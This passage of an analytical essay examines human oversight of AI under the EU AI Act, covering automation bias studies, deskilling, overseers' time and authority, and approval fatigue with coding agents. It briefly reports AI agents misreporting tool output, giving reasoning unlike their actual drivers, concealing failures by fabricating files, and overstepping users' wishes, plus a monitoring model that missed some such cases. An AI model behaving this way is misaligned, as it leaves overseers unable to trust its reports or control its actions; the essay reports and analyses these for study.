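Discrimination is a harder error to detect, because a single biased recommendation can look reasonable. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest experiment with professionals on this problem. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. In the summer of 2023, each participant chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan.

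The applicants were real people who had earlier taken part in a test. Job applicants had added up numbers for five minutes, and loan applicants had decided how much of a sum of money to return to a lender. The professionals saw each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. They earned more if the applicants they chose had added up more numbers or returned more money.

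The researchers divided the professionals into three groups. One had no AI, and another got grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The third got grades from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed neither AI closely. When it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. They were no less likely to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory, than the fair one. The grades still affected the outcome. Participants favoured women without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and discriminated against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did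 not reduce nationality bias.

Participants mostly made their own decisions, but the generic AI still led them to discriminate. The group that used it made more than 5,700 choices, and a weak pull in one direction is enough to shift the average. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. Algorithm aversion describes how rarely people complied, but it doesn't quite fit the direction in which the generic AI moved them. The safest reading is that both tendencies were at work.

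The Commission has published two accurate summaries of the same data that suggest different lessons. The EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers had "largely ignored AI advice", which sounds like stubbornness. The EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they were just as likely to follow AI whether or not it was fair, which sounds more like gullibility.

The paper and the summaries call these professionals overseers, but in the experiment they chose the applicants themselves, which makes them users who received advice. Their pay also gave them little reason to look for discrimination. The researchers found that the generic models predicted applicants' performance correctly about 91% of the time and the fair ones about 85%, and that most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI they were given. Participants who corrected for the bias could lose money. In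 later interviews, 13 participants said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

Participants in a University of Washington hiring experiment deferred more to recommendations than the professionals in Italy and Germany did. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, the participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Their choices came to mirror the bias in the recommendations. One intervention reduced this bias by 13%. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants had little besides the recommendation to separate them. The professionals in Italy and Germany may have deferred less because they had firm views about interviews, income and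 education.

### Experts are misled too

Similar results appear among professionals doing realistic tasks. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians used MRI scans to diagnose a torn ligament in the knee. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. In the study's randomised crossover design, each clinician worked both with and without the AI, in random order. This allows researchers to look for scans that a clinician reads correctly alone but wrongly with the AI.

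The figure is a share of errors, so it doesn't show how many errors there were or whether the AI did more harm than good. If the clinicians would have made 100 errors unaided, and the AI prevented 76 of these but misled them into 20 new ones, 44 errors would remain. Automation bias would account for 45.5% of them, even though the tool had more than halved the total. The study is therefore good evidence that AI can lead specialists to abandon a correct reading, but it is not by itself a reason to take the tool away from them.

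The clinicians were users, and their task was close to that of the radiologist reading the head CT scan. She could easily be misled in the same way, though her situation differs in that a brain bleed looks very different from a torn ligament and she may be reading at four in the morning.

Aviation has older evidence of the same kind. In a 1998 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, every pilot shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, although they insisted in interviews that they would never do so on such an alert alone. This supports the worry that awareness of automation bias, which is all that Article 14 requires, may not be enough.

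Studies of people whose job is monitoring are rarer in this literature. One of the closest tests is a 2005 simulation by Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman, in which experienced air traffic controllers monitored aircraft that kept their own distance from one another. A device warned of possible conflicts several minutes ahead. When it failed to warn of one near the end, considerably fewer controllers noticed the conflict than when they had been looking for conflicts without the device. Their role was very like an overseer's, and having a good tool made them worse at catching the case it missed. The device was far simpler than modern AI, but the controllers' difficulty didn't depend on how it worked inside.

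### Losing the ability to check

Some evidence from medicine also supports Bainbridge's warning that operators lose skills they no longer practise. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when doctors who are used to this software work without it.

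*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a retrospective study of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four centres in Poland. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI software, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The difference was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it persisted when the researchers adjusted for other factors.

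The finding comes from real patients and doctors with long experience, which makes it hard to ignore. But the study compared two periods without random assignment, so the patients may have differed between the periods, or detection may have been falling for some other reason. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill acquired over many years. The doctors may have lost something more like a habit of searching, which they could perhaps recover quickly. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) has since taken up the question with a prospective trial, which follows doctors with different levels of experience forward in time.

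The Polish doctors were users of the software, and the study measured how well they worked without it, not how many of its errors they caught. The two are closely related, because to notice an adenoma that the software hasn't marked, a doctor has to find it herself, just as she does when working alone. If that skill fades, the hospital loses both its check on the software and its fallback. It may not notice the loss, because its results with the software switched on could remain excellent.

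### What differed when people caught errors

The most encouraging result from real work comes from an American hotline for reports of suspected child abuse, where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. In a 2020 paper that In-Mind cites as a promising example, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff were users of the tool, but they were experienced and their decisions mattered, and nobody had told them about the faulty scores.

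Independent information probably explains much of this. Both groups saw a risk score, but the hotline staff also had the caller's account of what was happening to the child, so they could notice when a wrong score conflicted with it. Green and Chen's participants had no comparable information to check the score against. Similarly, a radiologist can check a system's output against the scan, but a loan officer who has only a credit score has no way to check it.

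Domain skill also matters, as the bird pictures show, but it has to be measured relative to the system's. A competent person becomes less useful as the system overtakes her, unless she has knowledge the system lacks. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found that online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. Experiments on crowdworkers may therefore understate what professionals can do, though the knee scans show that experts can fail too.

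How often errors occur affects whether people look for them. The officials who rejected most of the automated matches on air passengers were checking a system that was usually wrong, whereas the controllers in Metzger and Parasuraman's simulation encountered a single failure after a long run of correct warnings. In laboratory work from 1993, Parasuraman and other colleagues found that people caught failures much better when the automation's reliability varied over time than when it stayed constant, apparently because people stop checking a tool that performs steadily.

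Errors can also become harder to detect as technology improves. In 2023, The Parliament Magazine pointed out that millions of users had easily spotted factual errors by ChatGPT. In-Mind's more recent overview notes that such errors are getting harder to recognise, because wrong answers are often as persuasive as right ones. A good system's remaining errors are also likely to be difficult to spot, since developers will have fixed the obvious ones.

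The effort overseers put into checking also matters. *Check the box!* describes an experiment on software that preselects job applicants. Some participants were told that the system could make errors, others were reminded emphatically that they were responsible for the decision, and the extent to which the screen summarised the data varied. How intensively participants verified the recommendations affected the quality of their decisions. Since thorough checking takes time, this suggests that time pressure would make decisions worse, but the experiment wasn't designed to vary the time available.

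Whether incentives help is less clear. Green and Chen paid participants for accurate forecasts, but the participants still did worse than the algorithm. Payment can make people try harder, but it can't give them information they weren't shown. Gaudeul and colleagues paid professionals for performance regardless of fairness, and the professionals made discriminatory choices. The harm from rewarding overseers for the wrong thing may therefore exceed the benefit of rewarding them for the right thing.

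Researchers have also tried to change what the person sees. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* reports an experiment in which an algorithm learned to give advice only when it was likely to help. The resulting human decisions had smaller racial disparities in both false positives and false negatives than the algorithm's own predictions. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* tested a similar idea in a simulation of doctors working with AI, where a second model withheld predictions that were likely to be poor. Withholding predictions helped when the simulated doctors were better than the AI, but showing all of them was better when the AI was stronger. Because the doctors were simulated, the result depends on assumptions about how often real doctors would accept a recommendation.

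Dividing the task between people and AI is perhaps the most promising change. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that did this, too few to show a clear benefit. By 2026, dividing the task was associated with better results than people achieved alone, and better results than whichever of the two performed better alone. This association doesn't establish that the division caused the improvement, and a person doing one part of a task isn't checking the AI's part.

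Reviews of the subject recommend many other remedies, such as training, AI literacy and more transparency. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, an October 2026 survey of those reviews, found that they mostly present the remedies as recommendations or design principles, without pooling evidence on whether they work. Individual experiments have tested some remedies, such as interfaces that make people think before they accept an answer, but the reviews don't estimate, for example, how many more errors a hospital's radiologists would catch after a day's training.

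### From users to assigned overseers

How far this applies to overseers depends on their role. The reading radiologist is the easiest case because she is also a user, so the studies of skilled users fit her fairly well. They give reason to expect that she will catch a worthwhile share of the tool's errors and that it will sometimes mislead her, but the hospital can't learn from them how often each will happen.

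A person can't detect an error she has no evidence of. This finding is close to a matter of logic, so it should hold for overseers of every kind. If amateurs who had only the algorithm's inputs couldn't improve on it, giving a qualified person the same information is unlikely to be enough. She would also need some knowledge that isn't in the system.

The numbers carry over much less well. The AI in the bird and hotel experiments was wrong in 27 cases out of 100, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep using a tool with that error rate. Signal detection theory suggests that overseers of the same ability would do worse with a tool that is wrong in 1 case out of 100. Most experiments also end within about an hour, too soon for boredom or long familiarity to have much effect.

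Field studies avoid some of these problems but usually measure what a tool adds to people's work. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, gave workers an algorithm's risk score for some children and withheld it for others. It measured actual harm to the children and found that having the tool reduced racial disparities among those with low risk scores. This is an important result about professionals as users of a tool, but it leaves open what their judgment added to the score.

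None of the discrimination studies tested people whose job is to look for patterns across many cases, as the senior radiologist or the clinical safety officer does. The professionals in Italy and Germany saw 12 pairs of applicants, one after another, and had no way of noticing that an AI was marking women down overall. An auditor with a table of results by gender might have noticed quickly. Overseers assigned to look for such patterns may well do much better than the users in the experiments, because their task is different and in some ways easier. But after a year in which the table had shown no problems, they might equally do worse, as the air traffic controllers did.

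It is also not known whether making someone responsible for oversight changes how they check for errors. A radiologist whose hospital tells her that she is now responsible for catching an AI tool's errors may start to read unflagged scans more carefully, or she may work as before. In principle, researchers could easily test this by taking people with the same training, assigning half to make the decision and half to oversee it, and counting the errors each group caught. None of the experiments described here did so.

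## Do overseers have the time, information and authority the law assumes?

A radiologist who is able to catch the CT tool's errors may still miss them if she has forty scans waiting, can't see which images the tool analysed, or expects to get into trouble whenever she disagrees with it. Lawyers and critics draw different conclusions from cases like hers.

On one reading, the law assumes overseers have powers that they lack in practice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) object in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that rules such as the AI Act list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they can realistically do it at each decision. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also lists doubtful assumptions, including that overseers have the authority to decide, working controls and a clear idea of what to do.

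On the other reading, Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can effectively oversee, and Article 26 requires deployers to appoint suitable people and support them. Article 14 makes no claim about what overseers can already do. If an overseer turns out to be powerless, the problem is that a provider or deployer has failed in a duty, not that the definition is wrong.

The second reading fits the text better, but a law can sensibly require only what somebody can supply. A hospital can hire another radiologist and stop its managers from punishing overrides, but it can't make anyone stay attentive for eight hours. The complaint that the law presumes powers overseers lack is therefore stronger when it concerns the limits of the human mind than when it concerns working conditions. The duty reading also implies that a provider could not lawfully put a high-risk system on the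 EU market if no arrangement would let people oversee it effectively, a consequence its supporters rarely discuss.

### Ninety seconds each

Suppose a benefits officer has to review 300 recommendations in a 7.5-hour day. She has 90 seconds for each if she takes no breaks and does no other work. If 30 of the cases look doubtful and she spends ten minutes on each of those, she has about 33 seconds for each of the other 270. She also has to work out which 30 are doubtful.

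Whether 90 seconds is enough depends on the task. The EDPS points out that it takes less time to confirm that a picture shows someone driving than to judge whether the driver is breaking the law. The officer's task is closer to the second.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, found evidence of this problem in recruitment. In March 2026 it reported on its dealings with more than 30 employers, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. Most believed their software only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose whom to take forward. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that in practice the employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. When there were many applications, managers tended to read the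 high-scoring ones and were unlikely to look at the rest.

In the ICO's case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review all of the scores, but she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as rubber-stamped and therefore solely automated. The same person can thus be meaningfully involved in the decisions about some candidates but not in the rejections, where human involvement is most needed.

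The ICO's remedy supports the duty reading, but it gives UK employers a choice. They must either change the process so that somebody properly considers every candidate, or accept that the decisions are automated and apply the legal safeguards for automated decisions. Having a powerless reviewer does not in itself breach UK law, but relying on one to avoid the safeguards does. Employers in the EU will not have this choice under the AI Act, because a high-risk recruitment system needs an overseer even if the employer openly automates the rejections.

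Giving overseers more time costs money, and organisations usually buy the software to save time. To give the benefits officer's 300 cases five minutes each, the office would need 25 hours of work a day, or more than three officers. The office could have people check only a sample, but the EDPS notes that such checks come after the decisions have taken effect and don't help anyone whose case isn't in the sample.

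Overseers' working conditions matter, as well as the time they have. The EDPS describes moderators at social media subcontractors who have seconds to judge whether a flagged post is harmful. Some of the posts show graphic violence or child abuse, and the moderators often have no counselling. More time alone would probably not be enough for them to judge carefully.

### What the overseer gets to know

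Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the category, but according to the EDPS, they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and the way the system presented its results made it hard to tell whether they suited a particular person. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers reportedly lacked the training to interpret scores for the risk of severe partner violence, and were unsure how to use them.

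Only the systems' designers could have supplied some of the missing information, such as what a score means and when it is likely to be wrong. But the Polish advisers' employer had to decide which circumstances justified an exception under local policy. The AI Act's division of duties between provider and deployer makes sense here, as long as both carry them out.

An employer could also formally meet the requirement to instruct an overseer with little effort. On an Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Johann Laux imagines appointing an overseer and handing her two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are bad. Finding out whether the instruction worked would require testing her afterwards, which Laux says is slow and expensive. Maxine Setiawan of the consultancy Accenture adds that the people who use a tool are often far removed from the company that developed it and may not know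 how to spot an error.

### Permission to disagree

The Polish advisers had the formal power to override, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Forbidding overrides would clearly breach Article 26, because it denies advisers the necessary authority. The ICO similarly expects a reviewer to have the discretion and authority to alter a recruitment decision, and the qualifications and training to disagree with the tool.

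Overseers sometimes need authority over more than single cases. In 2020, the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Changing one pupil's grade doesn't correct a rule that marks down whole schools. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

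From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with tax records and issued debt notices where they differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices and could in theory stop them. The EDPS reports that many passed them without proper review, partly because performance targets put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy. The scheme also often calculated debts by spreading a year's income evenly across every fortnight, which had no basis in law. To correct this, staff would have had to reject the method itself, which they had no authority to do.

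Even without a target or a ban, an overseer may worry about what will happen to her if she overrides the system and it turns out to have been right. The EDPS says that overseers can exercise their power only if they don't fear consequences from their employer, whether explicit or implied. The two possible mistakes don't expose her equally. If she follows a wrong recommendation, she can point to the system, but if she overrides a correct one, the mistake is hers alone. (She may still take the blame for following it if the harm is serious enough, as the critics warn.)

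The AI Act doesn't expressly protect an overseer from reprisal. It extends EU whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act, but an overseer who rejects a risk score isn't reporting a breach. A court could read protection into the Act's requirement of "necessary support". Legislators were more explicit in the GDPR, which forbids organisations to dismiss or penalise their data protection officer for doing the job.

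### Causes the provider can't control

The duty to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias is the clearest example of a duty that falls on only one of the organisations able to fulfil it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14, which imposes this duty, is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias explicitly. The duty falls on the provider, but the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, and many of its causes are there too.

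Laux and Ruschemeier draw on the psychological literature to list causes of automation bias, including tiredness, personality, training, accountability for results, interface design, workload, task complexity and the social environment. The vendor of the CT tool controls the interface and the manual, but the hospital decides how many scans the radiologist reads on a night shift and influences whether her colleagues mind if she is slow. If she approves a wrong output at the end of a double shift, the vendor might still have done everything Article 14 could reasonably require.

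Article 26 does not mention automation bias among the deployer's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier argue for reading it together with Article 14, so that the "necessary" competence, training and support include making overseers aware of the bias as far as the deployer can. They call this interpretation plausible, but no court has yet ruled on it. It also covers only awareness, and not other measures that could reduce the bias, such as a shorter worklist.

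They try to close the gap with the word "effectively" in Article 14. If awareness is not enough to make oversight effective, they think providers and deployers must take proportionate measures that research supports. By the same argument, a vendor that added a paragraph about automation bias to the manual without checking whether the warning worked would have no basis for calling oversight effective.

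This is the strongest version of the duty reading, and it seems right about providers. It is weaker for deployers because the word "effectively" appears in the article that binds providers. A hospital's lawyer could argue that legislators would have mentioned workloads if they had wanted to regulate them.

Laux and Ruschemeier also see a risk in the Act naming only automation bias and not the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion. A provider anxious to comply could design its tool to make overseers doubt everything, and the hospital and its patients would then lose the benefit of the correct outputs that overseers rejected. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the omission might reflect a choice to tolerate human errors as long as people keep the power to decide.

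Enforcement would be difficult because one can rarely tell from a single wrong decision that automation bias caused it. The radiologist might have made the same mistake without the tool. Laux and Ruschemeier want the Act's technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that legal requirements can change with the evidence. That is sensible, but the evidence on remedies is still so thin that a hospital might learn little from such a standard.

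### Three months of reading chats

Much of the above concerns workplaces with plainly bad conditions. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) studied a workplace with fairly good conditions, following eight tutors on a university statistics course through three months of their ordinary job. Cedric Faas had also led the earlier short workshops with twelve graders.

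Students on the course used an AI learning assistant for weekly exercises. Besides teaching and grading, the tutors read anonymised logs of these chats, looked for undesirable behaviour by the assistant, and wrote feedback on at least five conversations a week. The 159 students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, which nobody could have reviewed as they happened. Because the tutors worked from logs, they could skip most of these interactions.

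The project was action research, in which researchers try to improve a situation while they study it. One researcher sat in on twelve weekly meetings. The tutors answered four questionnaires and took part in two workshops, after six and twelve weeks. Between the workshops, the researchers changed the interface.

The tutors found the workload manageable and had considerable freedom in how they did the work, but they disliked it because it was repetitive and they couldn't see whether their feedback changed anything. One called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". Another said that giving feedback on the assistant's misbehaviour felt like "a dopamine hit", but such moments were rare. The tutors mentioned the task less and less at the weekly meetings.

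The tutors were right to wonder about their influence. For most of the course, they could report problems but not fix them. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of their feedback before letting it affect students, so the team used it to change the assistant's instructions only once, in week nine. The change mainly made explanations shorter and hints less revealing.

The tutors also lacked an agreed standard. One tutor noticed that he had marked something as a problem in one chat and its opposite as a problem in another. In the first workshop, the tutors described the judgements as subjective, and by the second, several were asking for shared guidance. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface could solve this. An interface can display a standard or show tutors where they disagree, but somebody has to decide how the assistant ought to behave and take responsibility for that decision.

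Of the six interface changes, the tutors most valued a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. They had already been sharing chats through private channels, which suggests how much they wanted company. Commenting on their feedback and changing the assistant more often might also have helped. Some tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers, but the researchers warn that an overseer who learns from a system may become less able to judge it independently.

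Eight tutors on one course can't represent overseers in general, and they used the new interface for only about three weeks. The stakes were low, and the study didn't count how many of the assistant's errors they caught. But it shows that manageable hours and freedom aren't enough to make oversight feel worth doing. An employer could give overseers the standard and the evidence of their effect that these tutors lacked. The AI Act doesn't list either among the things a deployer must provide, though a generous reading of "support" might include both.

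### Approving an agent's next step

The tutors read conversations that had already ended, but somebody using an AI agent often has to make decisions while it works, and she has her own task to finish. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a fault may have to approve a file edit, then a command, then a software installation. Each request makes her an overseer and delays the repair she wants. The hospital's radiologist has a similar conflict of roles but has to resolve it less often.

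According to Mitchell and colleagues, the programmer can't simply read more carefully, because an agent produces plans, reasoning, messages to other components and records of its tool use faster than a person can review them. Some of this material may also be false. Agents can invent tools that don't exist, misreport a tool's output, or give reasoning that doesn't match what drove their actions. Research found that experienced developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

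Users may stop paying close attention to what they approve after many requests, which is known as approval fatigue. The software's design encourages this form of rubber-stamping. After dozens of harmless requests, users learn to see reading them as a waste of time, and they may miss a harmful request that looks similar.

Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. A user who refuses one request in fourteen must be judging some of them, and most of what a good agent proposes is presumably harmless, so the high approval rate does not necessarily mean that users are rubber-stamping. Spanish police officers agreed with a domestic violence risk tool in 95% of cases, according to an audit that the EDPS cites. Neither figure measures how often people approved something they should have refused.

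Many users turn off approval requests. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code had it approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step (being "in the loop") to watching and stepping in when necessary (being "on the loop").

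This interpretation is plausible, and the change might improve oversight if users save their attention for important decisions. But the figures can't confirm it, because a user may interrupt to stop the agent from deleting a database or just to change the colour of a button. The data also come from the company that sells the product, and they mainly describe programmers, who can often undo a mistake.

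Anthropic's auto mode replaces many of the requests for human approval with a second AI model that tries to block dangerous actions. In the company's own tests, this model missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Laux argues on the Oxford Internet Institute podcast that agents work too fast for people to oversee them meaningfully without such technical help. He compares the result to a hall of mirrors, because the overseer then depends on AI to see what the AI is doing.

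### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell and colleagues worry about long-term effects as well as immediate ones. They extend Bainbridge's argument about lost practice to AI agents, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who hands work to an agent has fewer occasions to look for evidence, compare explanations or learn about the subject, so she becomes worse at judging the agent's output and relies on it more. A newcomer may never acquire the skill.

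In some studies, people lost skills or thought less critically after relying on AI. In others, people took fluent writing or citations as a sign that an answer was accurate. There is also early evidence that people show reduced connectivity between parts of the brain while writing essays with a language model. This finding is hard to interpret because a person doing less of the work would presumably show less brain activity anyway.

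This evidence doesn't fully support the slogan. Most of the studies concern people who used AI, and their skills most likely declined because they stopped doing the task themselves. A user who never checked an agent's work would probably lose as much skill as one who did, or more. It would be more accurate to say that delegation degrades the overseer. The distinction makes little practical difference for agents, because the person who delegates a task usually also has to oversee it.

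Mitchell and colleagues then describe how tired users could make the agents themselves worse. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how users respond. Suppose an agent proposes 100 plans, 10 of them bad. An alert user and a tired user both approve the 90 good plans, but the alert user rejects 8 of the bad ones and the tired user rejects only 2.

| | Alert user | Tired user |
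|---|---|---|
| Plans approved | 92 | 98 |
| Bad plans among those approved | 2 (2.2%) | 8 (8.2%) |

A developer who looked only at approvals would think the agent had improved. Training the agent on those approvals would reinforce whatever got the extra six bad plans approved, perhaps a confident summary that was easy to skim. Such summaries would make the next user less careful, and the developer would then train the agent on her approvals too.

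The paper calls this a potential loop and doesn't document a case of it. The loop depends on developers treating approval as a sign of success without checking it against anything else. The danger would be greater if an agent could learn which failures people tend to overlook. Research cited in the paper has found agents concealing failures, for example by substituting one source for another or fabricating a file.

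### Remedies, and who could apply them

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to treat the needs of overseers as seriously as the abilities of agents. An agent could ask for the user's view before showing its recommendation, or group related actions for one careful review instead of asking about each. It could request review only for steps with serious consequences and leave properties that need no human judgement to automatic checks.

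Employers could also require breaks, share long tasks among several people, drop targets that reward speed, and have staff regularly do the work without AI. They could plant known errors in an agent's output and give a break or further training to anyone who misses them. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results in performance reviews. Monitoring used this way would add to the fear of consequences that keeps overseers quiet.

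Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody oversee an agent if they stand to benefit from its output being approved. This is a poor fit for agents because it excludes nearly everyone who approves an agent's actions while using it for their own work. A company could assign a second person to the riskiest steps, but a freelance programmer has no colleague to take over and no employer to send her on a break, so she depends almost entirely on what the agent's developer has built.

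The paper answers three objections. The first is that the harm is exaggerated and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise partway through a longer plan. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. Search engines and agents do differ, but that doesn't show that people can't adapt. The rising number of interruptions among experienced Claude Code users suggests that some already are adapting, at least in how they divide their attention.

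The second objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. The paper partly agrees, and several of its proposals are improvements to the software. But it replies that a user needs skill and energy to use an explanation, and that no interface can shorten a session that has gone on too long. This is the paper's most convincing answer, and the tutors' experience supports it.

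The third objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers can build AI systems that reliably do what people want. One reply is that nobody has demonstrated this, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. Another is that training on users' preferences probably couldn't produce such systems by itself, because users tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers, including ones that make them less sceptical. Developers would have to check those preferences against some independent measure of how well people were overseeing the system.

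### When the AI Act's duties don't reach the user

An agent's purpose largely determines whether anyone has to give its user this kind of help. The European Commission has estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, according to Laux and Ruschemeier. An agent that fixes code or books hotels would not normally be high-risk, and Articles 14 and 26 then don't apply, even if it requests many approvals and its user is tired. A system's tendency to cause automation bias isn't one of the criteria for treating it as high-risk.

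A provider can also conclude that its system is not high-risk even though it is used in an area the Act lists, such as education or credit scoring. Article 6(3) allows this for certain limited functions if there is no significant risk of harm, but not if the system profiles people. One of these functions is detecting patterns in earlier decisions, as long as the system does not replace or influence a person's completed assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier object that providers classify their own systems without prior review by an authority, and that the Act sets no standard for the human review. Automation bias might make the human review worthless, but the duty to make people aware of the bias applies only to systems the provider has accepted are high-risk.

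Someone who lets an agent manage her personal email has no duties under Article 26 either, since private users aren't deployers. The freelance programmer is a deployer because she uses the agent for work, but this changes little if the system isn't high-risk.

The position is different for a company that uses an agent to rank job applicants, because that use is high-risk. Once the duties apply, the company will have to assign a suitable overseer and support her. If it has adapted a general-purpose agent to do the ranking, Article 25 may also make the company the provider, which must ensure that people can effectively oversee the system.

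The duty reading therefore protects the recruiter far better than the programmer. If the recruiter has no time to review the agent's rankings, a regulator can ask what the company did to support her. The AI Act requires the programmer's employer to take some measures to support AI literacy, but it does not require either the employer or the developer to ensure that she has time to read what she approves.

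## How could effective oversight be proved?

If a regulator asks the recruiter's employer whether its oversight works, the company can produce her job description, a training certificate and a log of her decisions. None of these shows how many wrong rankings she would catch. The company could test her to find out, but the AI Act doesn't expressly require a test, and nobody has settled what result would be good enough.

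### Checklists and tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of methods, from checklists to empirical tests. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that certain measures exist. The paper's sample items follow Article 14 closely: the overseer has been made aware that she may trust the system too much, she has had adequate training, and there is a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether the overseers notice wrong outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly.

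A checklist is easy to apply and catches some failures. It can reveal, without an experiment, that a hospital has no way to switch off the CT tool's reordering of the worklist. But a checklist can't measure how well anyone oversees the tool, and a longer list wouldn't solve this. Langer and colleagues note that auditors could go on adding items indefinitely, such as a limit on how long an overseer may work without a break. Tests would still be needed to find the right limit.

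Tests measure whether oversight works, but they require people who can design and interpret studies. Results from one hospital's night shift may not hold in another hospital, or in the same one after a software update or staff change. Langer and colleagues leave open how often tests should be repeated. They also doubt that single studies will settle questions such as which explanations help, so the requirements may have to be based on analyses that pool many studies.

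Neither method has an agreed threshold. Langer and colleagues worry that this uncertainty will deter small businesses with no compliance department from using AI. Almost any arrangement could also pass as compliant, because an organisation can argue afterwards that it chose the best option available. But a single threshold would be hard to choose, because someone overseeing autonomous vehicles may have to stay vigilant for hours, while someone overseeing credit scores may need training in ethical reasoning.

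Testers also lack a ground truth for fairness, because no system can satisfy every definition of it at once. An employer could partly avoid this problem by planting two applications that differ only in the applicant's name and giving them different scores, which almost everyone would call unfair. It could then check whether the recruiter notices. But the test wouldn't show whether she would notice a ranking that penalises career breaks, or whether she ought to object to it.

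Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by running a test when a checklist gives unclear results. But a checklist usually gives clear results. If the auditor ticks "adequate training", nobody has a reason to look further, even if the training changed nothing. It would be safer to base the decision about who must test on how much harm the system could do.

Gaube and colleagues' template for documenting oversight falls between the two. It uses open questions instead of tick boxes, covering what signals each overseer receives, how often she checks them, how her monitoring tools might fail and which measurable results, such as fewer errors, she should achieve. They tried it on four cases and found it useful for exposing gaps. However, a hospital could fill in every field without checking whether the answers are true.

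### Three standards of effectiveness

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Each of their three levels of ambition (handover, error detection and synergy) would need a different test.

To test handover, the hospital could switch the CT tool off in an unannounced drill and time how long urgent scans wait. Error detection is harder to test because the tool appears to be working, so testers need to know which of its outputs are wrong. To show synergy, the hospital would have to measure the errors made by the tool alone, the radiologists alone and the two together. Suppose that on the same 1,000 scans the tool makes 50 errors, the radiologists 40, and the combination 45. Adding the radiologists to the tool reduced errors, but there is no synergy because the radiologists made fewer errors alone.

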